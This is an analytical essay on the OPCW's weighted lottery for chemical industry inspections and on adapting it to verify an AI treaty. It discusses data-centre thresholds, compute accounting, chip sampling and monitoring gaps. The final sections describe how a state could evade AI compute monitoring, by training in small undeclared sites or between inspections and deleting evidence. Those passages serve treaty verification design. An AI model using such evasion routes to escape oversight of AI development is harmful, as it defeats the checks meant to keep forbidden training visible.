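Going back to giving every country an equal chance of inspection would be an extreme remedy. OPCW (2023) counted 79 countries with inspectable sites. If they had shared the 162 OCPF inspections planned for 2022 equally, each would have received about two. That would have reached the treaty's limit of two inspections per site per year in a country with one site, while a country with 1,000 sites would have received the same number.

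Recent official statements have focused more on the number of inspections than on how to share them. The UK welcomed the return to 241 industry inspections in 2027, which India also wanted, in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* in November 2025. It repeated its support in March 2026 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, and also backed the Industry Cluster's work on verification.

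A larger total number of visits makes them easier to share, because one country can receive more without another receiving fewer. But countries with the largest industries that are already at the limit of 20 cannot receive any more, so the additional visits would have to go to countries with fewer plants.

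## Checking whether the lottery does what it was built to do

Since 2013 the Secretariat has reported to States Parties every year on how the lottery performed, and its March 2023 report covers the plan for 2022. States Parties discussed the subject again in the Industry Cluster in 2024, according to the annual report (OPCW, 2025). The Secretariat's reports on the lottery can be used to check whether it meets three aims: sending inspectors to relevant sites, spreading visits among countries, and reaching enough sites for the prospect of a visit to matter.

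### What the reports can test

The Secretariat compares the selected sites with all inspectable sites by score, region and country. This shows whether the method produced the spread that States Parties wanted. It cannot show whether the A15 score picks out the plants that a weapons programme could most easily convert, because the Secretariat uses the same score to choose the sites and to judge the choice. If A15 overrated pesticide plants, inspectors would visit too many of them, and the Secretariat would still count those visits as successes.

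Testing the score would mean comparing it with the equipment inspectors find. The Secretariat made one such comparison in its 2008 history and found batch, multipurpose equipment far more often at sites with PSF plants than at others. This supports giving PSF plants extra weight, but it does not show that seven is the right number or test the other four factors.

The lottery would allow a fuller test. The computer draws a few low-scoring sites every year, and the Secretariat can work out each site's chance of being drawn. If inspectors found versatile batch reactors at three out of ten such sites, a statistician could use those chances to estimate how many low-scoring sites worldwide have them. The performance reports contain no such estimate.

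There are no violations with which to test the lottery more directly. The OPCW reported that inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 200 industry inspections in 2024, so they never failed to confirm that a site was free of Schedule 1 production. Eleven inspections ended with an issue requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declaration. These figures cover all four types of industry site. They suggest that the declarations behind the scores still have many gaps. Countries have become more punctual, though, and 76 of the 102 that declared their past activities in 2024 met the deadline.

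For 2020 to 2022, the reports describe planned visits rather than completed ones. During the pandemic, inspectors made only 55 of the 169 OCPF visits in the 2020 budget and 38 of the 162 in the 2021 budget, according to the OPCW. The 2022 budget paid for 110 visits, but the Secretariat analysed a plan of 162 because it thought that 110 would not accurately reflect the method's performance. The percentages for 2022 are therefore based on almost 50% more visits than were in the budget.

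### Targeting since 2012

When the Secretariat simulated the present method, it expected 54 per cent of inspections to go to high-scoring sites (100 or more), 30 per cent to medium ones and 16 per cent to low ones (below 10). The first year's results were close to these figures. The OPCW reported in 2013 that 50 per cent of the 2012 inspections were at high-scoring sites and 21 per cent at low-scoring ones. It attributed the difference to chemical plants that had updated their declarations after the simulation, and to the treaty's limit on inspections per country, which the simulation could not model.

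Under the previous method, high-scoring sites had received 30 per cent of inspections in 2011 and an average of 36 per cent from 2008 to 2011. The Secretariat called the change a significant improvement, but some of it may have come from the new scoring. The older percentages use A14 scores and the newer ones use A15, so a site's score could have reached 100 with no change at the plant. The 2013 report does not give the share of all inspectable sites that scored 100 or more under either version, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from better targeting and how much from rescoring.

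Later reports do include that share for A15. The last column of the table uses it to compare a high-scoring site's chance of inspection with any other site's.

| Inspection year | Inspections at high-scoring sites | High-scoring sites among all inspectable sites | Chance compared with other sites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 47% | 17% | 4.3 times |
| 2018 | 26% | 16% | 1.8 times |
| 2021 (plan) | 37% | 22% | 2.1 times |
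| 2022 (plan) | 40% | 22% | 2.4 times |

The lottery still favours high-scoring sites, but only about half as strongly as in 2014. Part of the rise from 26 to 40 per cent after 2018 came from an increase in the share of high-scoring sites worldwide.

In 2019 the OPCW suggested that the method was using up the high-scoring sites that inspectors had never visited. This is plausible, since inspectors visited about 79 of the roughly 700 high-scoring sites in 2014. At that pace they would have visited them all in about nine years if every visit had been a first visit and no new plants had opened. A site's score also drops after a visit, which takes most sites out of the high-scoring group for some time.

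Repeat inspections are a less convincing explanation. Recently inspected sites get lower scores, and the Secretariat raised the share of repeat inspections from 5 per cent in 2011 to 10 per cent in 2012, 15 per cent in 2013 and 20 per cent in 2014. But the high-scoring share was still 47 per cent in 2014.

The reports do not explain why the share of high-scoring sites grew from 16 to 22 per cent. The most likely reason is that a site's score recovers over time after an inspection. Sites inspected in the first years of the new method had regained most of their score by 2021.

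By 2019 the Secretariat had also changed its benchmark and was comparing each year's results with a simulation based on declarations from 2017. A newer simulation accounts for changes in the stock of sites, so it fairly tests whether the computer works as designed. It doesn't test the Secretariat's original forecast of 54 per cent for the method.

### Why the score hardly matters within a pool

The most awkward finding, which the OPCW reported in 2023, is that within a pool the score "has generally little to no impact" on which sites the computer draws. This matters most in pool A, which holds the top third of each country's uninspected sites and supplies roughly 70 per cent of all inspections. The table shows the scores of the sites in pool A and of those selected from it.

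| Pool A | Below 10 | From 10 up to 100 | 100 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All sites, 2021 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Selected sites, 2021 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| All sites, 2022 | 14% | 49% | 37% |
| Selected sites, 2022 | 25% | 33% | 42% |

The Secretariat's wording is more favorable than the figures support. In both years, a low-scoring site in pool A was about one and a half times as likely to be in the plan as a high-scoring one. Chance is a poor explanation, because pool A supplied about 113 of the 162 inspections in the 2022 plan. A draw that ignored the score would have picked about 16 low-scoring sites on average, but the plan contained about 28. The 2021 plan shows nearly the same pattern.

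The reports do not say why this happens. What follows is an inference from the published formula.

The Secretariat ranks sites within each country, so a low-scoring site gets into pool A most easily in a country with a few simple plants. Sites in small countries also have the best individual odds of selection, so the formula tends to favour the low-scoring sites in pool A.

A country with 300 sites in pool A that score 100 each would get 9.66 geographical points, or 0.03 per site, while a country with a single site there that scores 5 would get 1.5 points for that site. The geographical half of the formula is expected to favour the small country's site, but the technical half, which is meant to reward relevance, favours it too. The large country's scores add up to 30,000, which gives it 87.6 technical points, or 0.29 per site. The small country's site gets 2.1 technical points, about seven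 times as many as each site in the large country, even though its score is only a twentieth of theirs.

The square root causes most of this, because the Secretariat applies it to a country's total score before dividing the points among its sites. The treaty's limits on inspections per country add to the effect by shifting inspections from large countries to others whose sites may score lower.

Almost all the targeting therefore comes from the division into pools, whose typical scores differ widely.

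The Secretariat could give the score more weight by using it to divide a country's whole chance of inspection among its sites, instead of only half. The number of inspections each country can expect would stay the same. In large countries, this would move visits towards the most relevant sites. But a site with the minimum score would have almost no chance of a visit, which the lottery was meant to prevent. The change would make no difference in a country with one site in the pool, because that site gets the country's whole chance either way. Lowering that site's odds would mean giving the country fewer inspections, which would reopen the argument over fairness.

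The Secretariat also gave conflicting accounts of low-scoring sites in its 2019, 2022 and 2023 reports. In the findings of each report, it wrote that the method had selected relatively more of them, but in the conclusions it wrote that the method was selecting relatively fewer. Both statements could be true if the first compares the results with earlier years and the second compares them with a purely random draw, but the Secretariat named no baseline for either.

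A simpler explanation is that somebody copied the second statement from an older report. The OPCW used nearly the same sentence in its 2015 conclusions, when the statement matched the findings. The figures for pool A support "more". Low-scoring sites from that pool alone made up about 17 per cent of the whole 2022 plan, and pools B and C contain far more of them, so the total must have been above the 16 per cent that the Secretariat originally expected.

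### How inspections spread among regions and countries

The method has no rule for balancing regions, so each region's share of inspections depends on where the sites are and on how the formula treats each country. The regions' shares of inspectable OCPFs have hardly changed since 2012, when Asia had 58 per cent, but their shares of inspections have changed more.

| Regional group | Sites, 2022 plan | Inspections, 2012 | Inspections, 2014 | Inspections, 2022 plan |
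|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asia | 59% | 43% | 41% | 51% |
| Western Europe and Others | 31% | 42% | 39% | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Asia still gets a smaller share of inspections than its share of sites would suggest, and Eastern Europe gets about twice its share. The square roots and the country limits should produce this pattern if a few countries with very large chemical industries have most of Asia's sites. The gap for Asia has narrowed from 15 percentage points in 2012 to eight. One probable cause is that countries with medium-sized industries, many of them in the Western group, have been running out of uninspected sites, which leaves more of the first inspections for countries with the largest industries.

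The Executive Council's goal was to include at least 50 per cent of the countries with inspectable sites, and 60 per cent if possible. The 2022 plan included 42 of the 79 countries, or 53 per cent, and the 2021 plan included 44, or 56 per cent. Both plans met the minimum but missed the higher goal, which would have required 48 countries. Of the 42 countries in the 2022 plan, 41 were due at least one OCPF inspection, and one was due only inspections related to scheduled chemicals. A plan limited to the 110 visits that the 2022 budget allowed would probably have included fewer countries and might have missed the minimum.

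The Secretariat also compares the number of countries that received OCPF inspections with its own forecast, which is a much easier test to pass. The forecast in its recent reports is 32, and every result has been higher. But 32 is only about 40 per cent of the countries with inspectable sites, so a result that matched the forecast could still fall well short of the Council's minimum. The forecast was low because the simulation left out the country limits.

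In the first report, the Secretariat predicted OCPF inspections in 35 countries under the 2011 method and 38 under the old one. That does not fit very well with the later reports, which describe the method as a response to the falling number of countries inspected. Inspections took place in 39 countries in 2012 and 47 in 2014, as the number of budgeted inspections and the share of repeat inspections grew. The number of countries was 47 again in 2016, then fell to 42 in 2017 and 40 in 2018, with the budget unchanged at 169 inspections.

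The number of inspections a single country receives still depends a good deal on chance. Countries with 105 to 160 sites had between two and nine OCPF inspections each in the 2022 plan, and between five and ten in the 2021 plan. A national authority that receives nine inspections in one year therefore has no reason to think that anyone singled it out.

### How long an average site can wait

The number of OCPF inspections rose for several years, levelled off and then fell sharply. Inspectors made 127 in 2011, 137 in 2012, 147 in 2013 and 169 a year from 2014 to 2019. The budget provided for 169 again in 2020, 162 in 2021 and 110 in 2022, 35 per cent fewer than in 2020.

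The number has since partly recovered, to 137 in 2024 and 130 in 2025. Total industry inspections have followed a similar pattern.

| | 2015–2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All industry inspections per year | 241 | 82 | 80 | 160 | 196 | 200 | 200 |

Late payments threatened the 2025 programme, but inspectors completed all 200 of the year's visits. In October, when they had made 154, the Director-General warned the Executive Council that late payments by major contributors could force him to curtail activities such as inspections (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The organisation had to draw €3 million from its reserve at the start of that month and expected to need the remaining €5.2 million before the end of it.

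In 2016 there were 4,161 inspectable OCPFs, counting those that inspectors had already visited and those they had not. The 169 inspections that year reached 4.1 per cent of them. If each year is treated as an independent draw with the same odds, the chance that an average site escapes for ten years is:

**(1 − 0.041)¹⁰ ≈ 0.66**

An average site thus had about a two in three chance of going a decade without an inspection. In 2024 there were 137 inspections among 4,441 sites, or 3.1 per cent, and at that rate the chance rises to 73 per cent. A site would reach an even chance of at least one inspection after about 17 years at the 2016 rate, and after about 22 years at the 2024 rate.

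A government that converted a plant for two years and then changed it back would face roughly an 8 per cent chance of a routine visit during that time at the 2016 rate and 6 per cent at the 2024 rate. Inspectors who visited would still have to notice the conversion.

The chance of inspection varies widely around the average. Sites that inspectors had never visited had a 4.9 per cent chance in 2016. At that rate, a site has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without an inspection. In the country with the most uninspected sites, the treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year would leave more than 80 per cent of those sites uninspected after ten years, however large the OPCW's budget was.

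The pandemic and errors in declarations have also reduced coverage. The pandemic prevented 238 of the 331 OCPF inspections budgeted for 2020 and 2021, or about 17 months' work at the earlier pace. Errors in declarations waste a few more inspections each year. In 2024, inspectors arrived at three OCPFs and found that the sites were not open to inspection.

### When most countries run out of uninspected sites

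In three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites, inspectors have already visited all or nearly all of the OCPFs. In 2023 the OPCW expected about 15 more countries to reach that point within a few years. Four or five countries would then still have many sites that had never been inspected.

The 2022 data already showed the imbalance. More than half of the 79 countries had no site in pool A, and three-quarters had three or fewer. Another 15 had between four and 43, and four countries had between 50 and 350. The largest holding may be growing, since the Secretariat put it at 330 sites in each of the three pools in 2021 and 350 a year later, although both figures look rounded. There were so few inspections during the pandemic that newly declared plants could easily have outnumbered the sites inspectors visited.

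The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, so if only five countries had uninspected sites, there could be at most 100 first visits a year. The real number would be lower, because Schedule 3 inspections count towards the same limits and the smaller of the five countries may have limits below 20. With 137 OCPF inspections a year, as in 2024, at least 37 of them, or 27 per cent, would have to be repeat visits. If only four countries had uninspected sites, at least 42 per cent would have to be. The 2022 plan set aside about 10 per cent of inspections for repeat visits.

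New plants in other countries will continue to add a few uninspected sites, so the real figures should be somewhat lower. The Secretariat will probably still have to raise the share of repeat inspections well above its recent level. Under the Council's guidelines, inspectors should give priority to sites they have not visited, but the treaty increasingly prevents them from going where those sites are.

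As a result, inspectors would know every site in most countries and would return to check for changes, but in the four or five countries with the largest chemical industries, most companies could go decades without a first visit.

More repeat inspections could also weaken the targeting. The 2011 method does not divide pool D, which holds the inspected sites, into thirds, so the score can affect the draw there only through the formula that has so little effect in pool A. One remedy would be to divide pool D into thirds too. The Secretariat could do this country by country, as it does for uninspected sites, but a country with only one or two inspected sites would again have little or nothing to sort.

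## Applying the method to AI data centres

No treaty yet requires countries to declare AI data centres or open them to inspectors, but several groups have drafted rules for such a treaty. They face much the same problem as the chemical negotiators did, because AI chips are ordinary commercial equipment. A data centre's owner could use the same chips to run a customer-service chatbot or to create a model that the treaty forbids.

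The drafts that set numerical limits mainly restrict *training*, the computation that creates a model, and are looser on *inference*, the computation that runs a finished one. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

### What the proposals contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop work towards AI far smarter than people. It would have countries declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a yardstick, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would submit a register of their clusters within 120 days and update it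 at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor declared sites continuously.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four focus on verification methods and leave the thresholds open. The other four, all from 2025, are the institute's draft and three plans, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, one by Anthony Aguirre, and one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

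| Proposal | Regulates training runs above | Bans training runs above | Regulates computing speeds above | Same speed in H100s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | about 100 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |

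"Regulates" means monitoring in the institute's draft and licensing in the plans by Miotti and Aguirre. The last column is a conversion based on the institute's figure of 989 trillion operations a second for one H100. The smallest site covered is about 60 times larger in one plan than in another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look only at projects that use thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller ones.

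These papers cite the chemical treaty mainly to show that countries will accept inspectors. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) mentions OPCW inspections in one sentence. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty for its declarations of former weapons plants, its controls on transfers and its challenge inspections. They attribute the right to a challenge inspection to "Part IX", but the passage they quote is from Article IX of the treaty, which is unrelated to Part IX of the Verification Annex.

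The draft's version of the challenge inspection is also weaker in that the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue of policies includes on-site inspectors and challenge inspections but no weighted lottery for choosing sites. The design below is therefore an inference from the chemical rules, except where it credits a named proposal.

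### What should trigger a declaration

A trigger could be based on training compute, the number of chips or electrical power. Training compute is closest to what the drafts would limit, but it measures a training run rather than a building. Often only the operator knows the figure, and one run can use several sites. A limit on training therefore needs a second rule for deciding which buildings to watch.

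The number of chips at a site and their speed determine how long the site takes to perform a given amount of computation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about 28 hours.

A chip count also needs a rule for which chips to count together, just as the chemical treaty needed definitions of a plant and a plant site. The institute's draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by fast links or work on the same task over a network. A company could not avoid the threshold by splitting 32 chips between two connected buildings.

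One advantage of using power as a trigger is that electricity companies already record it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. But smelters, chip factories, large hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines can draw as much, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Without a further test, a power trigger would put many sites that have no AI chips on the list.

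The trigger also affects whether anyone can detect a site that a country has left off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find centres above 10 megawatts because of their unusual cooling equipment. Their conclusion rests on one study, in which a classifier recognised every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. The inspection lottery covers only declared sites. A treaty with a trigger of 16 would therefore have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police to find most of the small sites missing from the list.

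### How a fixed number ages

A threshold set in tonnes refers to the same amount of a chemical now as it did in 1997, when the Convention took effect. A numerical threshold in an AI treaty would go out of date, and would do so faster in some units than in others.

Hardware is the easier problem. If the trigger is a count of physical chips, each new generation lets an owner keep more computing power below it. Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents fixes this. But as computing power gets cheaper, each year more small firms and universities will own the equivalent of 16 H100s, so the list would grow even if nobody did anything more dangerous.

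Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A trigger of 10,000 H100s would have to drop to about 370 after three years and about 120 after four to keep covering the same level of ability. In four years, the sites that matter could shrink from ones a satellite can find to ones the size of a shipping container. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

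A power trigger ages fastest, since better chips and better algorithms both reduce the electricity needed.

The institute's draft would ban research into more efficient training methods and AI chips, so that its thresholds go out of date more slowly. It would also let the head of its technical body change the thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is much quicker than renegotiating a number in a treaty, but it lets one official decide for a month which companies the rules cover.

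### What an "exclusively" rule would let through

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to leave out data centres that do only other kinds of computing, such as weather forecasting or film effects.

This would be a bad rule because it would exempt a data centre based on how its owner used the chips last year, when the risk depends on how they could be used next. A refinery is exempt largely because its equipment is hard to use for anything else, but a weather centre that runs its models on 10,000 H100s could switch to training an AI model by loading different software. It could pass the institute's 10²⁴ limit over a weekend and then go back to forecasting.

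The word "exclusively" would also make countries declare too much. An ordinary cloud centre with 50,000 processors that are useless for large-scale training would lose its exemption if it installed one rack of 32 AI chips. The country would then have to declare the whole building, as with the refinery that added a small alcohol plant. The institute's draft avoids this by registering clusters of chips. Under the draft, countries should also avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixing them makes checking harder.

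It is safer to exclude sites by hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest excluding certain types of chip, as US export controls do, and possibly sites with only a few AI chips. A mine whose chips can only compute bitcoin hashes could then stay off the list however much power it used.

They are much less confident about excluding small sites. Several centres with, say, 5,000 chips each could train one model together over a network, and a government that wanted to break the treaty would have a strong reason to do this. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small centres.

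The institute's draft makes exceptions for training runs for work such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the chips used stay on the register. Military and intelligence centres also stay on the register, even if they do no AI work, although the draft allows less intrusive checks there.

### Which declared facts could go into a score

The chemical score is a guess about a plant's equipment, based on tonnages and trade codes. An AI score could use data on the equipment itself, because the institute's register would give the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them.

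Computing power is the obvious first factor. The speed of the links between chips is probably the second, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. A site built this way deserves a lower score than one with the same chips on a single fast network, provided that inspectors can confirm nobody has changed the cables.

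A site's history could be a third factor. Scher and colleagues expect centres that once trained the most advanced models to need closer monitoring. The operator's stated purpose should count for very little, for the same reason that an "exclusively" rule fails.

The most informative factor may be how much computing time the operator cannot account for. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator records what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The margin for unexplained time is small. If a site with 10,000 H100s accounted for 95 per cent of its time, the remaining 5 per cent would equal about 18 days of the whole site's computing each year. On the assumptions used above, that is enough for more than 15 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

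The institute's draft has something close to a score. Its technical body would vary the checks at each site according to how likely the site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. These two factors can conflict. A secret military cluster may be one of the most relevant sites in the country, but foreign inspectors would get less physical access to it because it is sensitive. The institute concedes that unequal treatment could weaken support for the agreement if countries see it as unfair.

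### Sampling sites or inspecting them all

The OPCW chooses which ordinary chemical plants to inspect by lottery because it can visit only about 3 per cent of them a year. Whether an AI inspectorate would need a lottery depends mostly on what makes a data centre subject to inspection.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared inspecting AI data centres with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker estimated that there were 100 to 1,000 large data centres, presumed that far fewer had the most advanced chips, and concluded that the direct cost would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar (up to ten times as much). Baker warned that these approximations were "extremely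 rough".

That was in 2023, and the industry has grown a great deal since. A separate estimate from July 2023, which Koopmanschap and Barten still use, gives 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts and is probably too low. More recent figures exist for chips than for buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, enough to fill about 2,000 centres with 10,000 chips each. The true number of centres with at least 10,000 chips must be lower, because some have far more and many chips are in smaller centres. An inspectorate that carried out as many inspections as the IAEA could visit every one of these sites each year instead of selecting them at random.

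A low threshold would reduce the share of data centres that inspectors could visit each year. The 2023 estimate is that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s. Not all of them have AI chips, but if they did, 2,900 visits a year would cover between 10 and 29 per cent of them, still several times the OPCW's rate.

The institute's draft would prohibit countries from keeping AI chips in so many places that monitoring them all is infeasible, and would let the technical body order them to move chips into fewer buildings. The OPCW does not have this option, because nobody can ask the chemical industry to move 4,000 plants onto 200 sites.

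Inspectors could also sample chips instead of buildings. They would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Baker gives a formula for the number they would have to examine, which for one round of checks a year comes to:

**n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)**

Here *N* is the number of declared chips, *M* is the number a violation would need and *p* is the chance of finding at least one of those *M* chips. Baker assumed a future with 2.5 billion chips, where a 90 per cent chance would require 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. With Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips and a violation that needs 10,000, the same chance would require about 4,650.

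This number is small for a worldwide check and does not depend on how the chips are spread among countries. But the check works only if an inspector can see that a chip is missing or that somebody has tampered with it. A chip that is in its rack but running a forbidden program would pass.

### The chemical formula with ten countries

Suppose a treaty does use a lottery, because money is short or because each visit is long and intrusive, and its drafters copy the OPCW's formula. Ten countries have declared data centres. State A has 100 with a total score of 10,000, and State B has 36 with a total score of 2,500. Eight smaller states have four centres each, and each of these states has a total score of 4. The example puts all the sites in one pool and leaves out the treaty's limits on inspections per country.

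| | A | B | Eight smaller states together | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Centres | 100 | 36 | 32 | 168 |
| Sum of scores | 10,000 | 2,500 | 32 | 12,532 |
| Share of all scores | 79.8% | 19.9% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Geographical points | 6 | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| Technical points | 51 | 26 | 16 | 93 |
| Share of inspections | 39% | 22% | 39% | 100% |
| Yearly chance for one centre, with 20 inspections | 8% | 12% | 25% | |

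The eight smaller states have 0.3 per cent of the total score but get 39 per cent of the inspections, slightly more than A gets. One of their centres, with a score of 1, is about three times as likely to be drawn as a centre in A with a score of 100.

The formula's fixed points and square roots cause this. In each half of the calculation, the eight smaller states together get eight fixed points, while A gets one. A's total score is 2,500 times that of a smaller state, but taking square roots reduces the ratio to 50, and adding the fixed point leaves A with about 25 times as many technical points. The effect is strongest in the geographical half, where the eight states have 19 per cent of the centres but 62 per cent of the points.

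Other rules would give very different results:

| Rule | A | B | Eight smaller states together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical formula | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Chemical formula without the fixed points | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| Technical points only | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Proportional to the number of centres | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| Proportional to the total score | 80% | 20% | 0.3% |

With 20 inspections a year, the last rule would give the eight states together about one visit every 20 years. Anyone who wanted to train a model unobserved would know to build there, which is the problem a lottery is meant to prevent. So although the last rule at first looks best for catching forbidden training, using technical points alone seems a better compromise, since each of the eight could still expect an inspection about every two or three years.

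The smaller states might still prefer to keep the chemical formula, because regular inspections could help them obtain chips. Under the institute's draft, only members may own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and Belfield proposes barring countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. A country inspected about once a year could show its suppliers a clean record instead of asking them to take its word. The visits would also not cost much for a country with four centres.

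A has the most to lose from a change. Its share would double under the last rule, to 16 visits out of 20, and each visit risks exposing commercial or military secrets. B's share would fall slightly if inspections followed the total score, but would rise from 22 to 28 per cent if the drafters kept only the technical points. If A and B are rivals, each also wants inspectors in the other's centres, but neither can get that without accepting more inspectors at home. The chemical formula lets both postpone that choice by sending two-fifths of the inspections elsewhere.

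### Where the comparison breaks down

The Convention's formula for choosing sites spreads inspections among countries. This suits the chemical industry fairly well, but advanced AI is far more concentrated in a few companies. Belfield argues that governance can focus on five to ten of the largest companies, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counts to the companies that own them. If one company runs most of the centres in country A and all those in three smaller countries, a draw spread across countries may still keep sending inspectors to that company. A lottery for AI data centres should probably sort sites by owner before country.

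Location also matters less for computing than for chemistry. A chemist has to be at the plant, but somebody in one country can rent chips in a second and work for a company in a third. The institute's draft makes each country responsible for its part of the arrangement. Belfield would build on rules that make American companies report large jobs that foreign customers run in their data centres. However, a site's score describes only the building. A low-scoring centre in a small state may be running one piece of a large training job for a customer in A, and an inspector who saw only that piece might find nothing wrong.

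The greatest difference is what an inspection can reveal. Converting a chemical plant takes time and can leave traces in pipes, waste and paperwork, so an inspector who comes once a year has some chance of noticing. A data centre that needs 28 hours for a forbidden training run could complete one the week after an inspection and delete the evidence long before the next. Scher and colleagues therefore require continuous checks at every declared site, and require the operator to switch the chips off where those checks cannot give enough assurance.

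Baker and colleagues want to reach similar confidence by combining security features in the chips, devices that monitor power use and network traffic, and evidence from staff and intelligence agencies. They warn that most of the technical methods still need years of development or testing against determined cheats.

If every declared site were under continuous watch, inspectors could use a lottery for a narrower purpose, such as choosing which recorded workloads to rerun to see whether they get the same result, or which cameras and seals to examine for tampering. These checks are too expensive to do everywhere, so weighted odds would still be useful. But the draw would be among workloads and devices, and a formula based on how many buildings a country has would be of little help.
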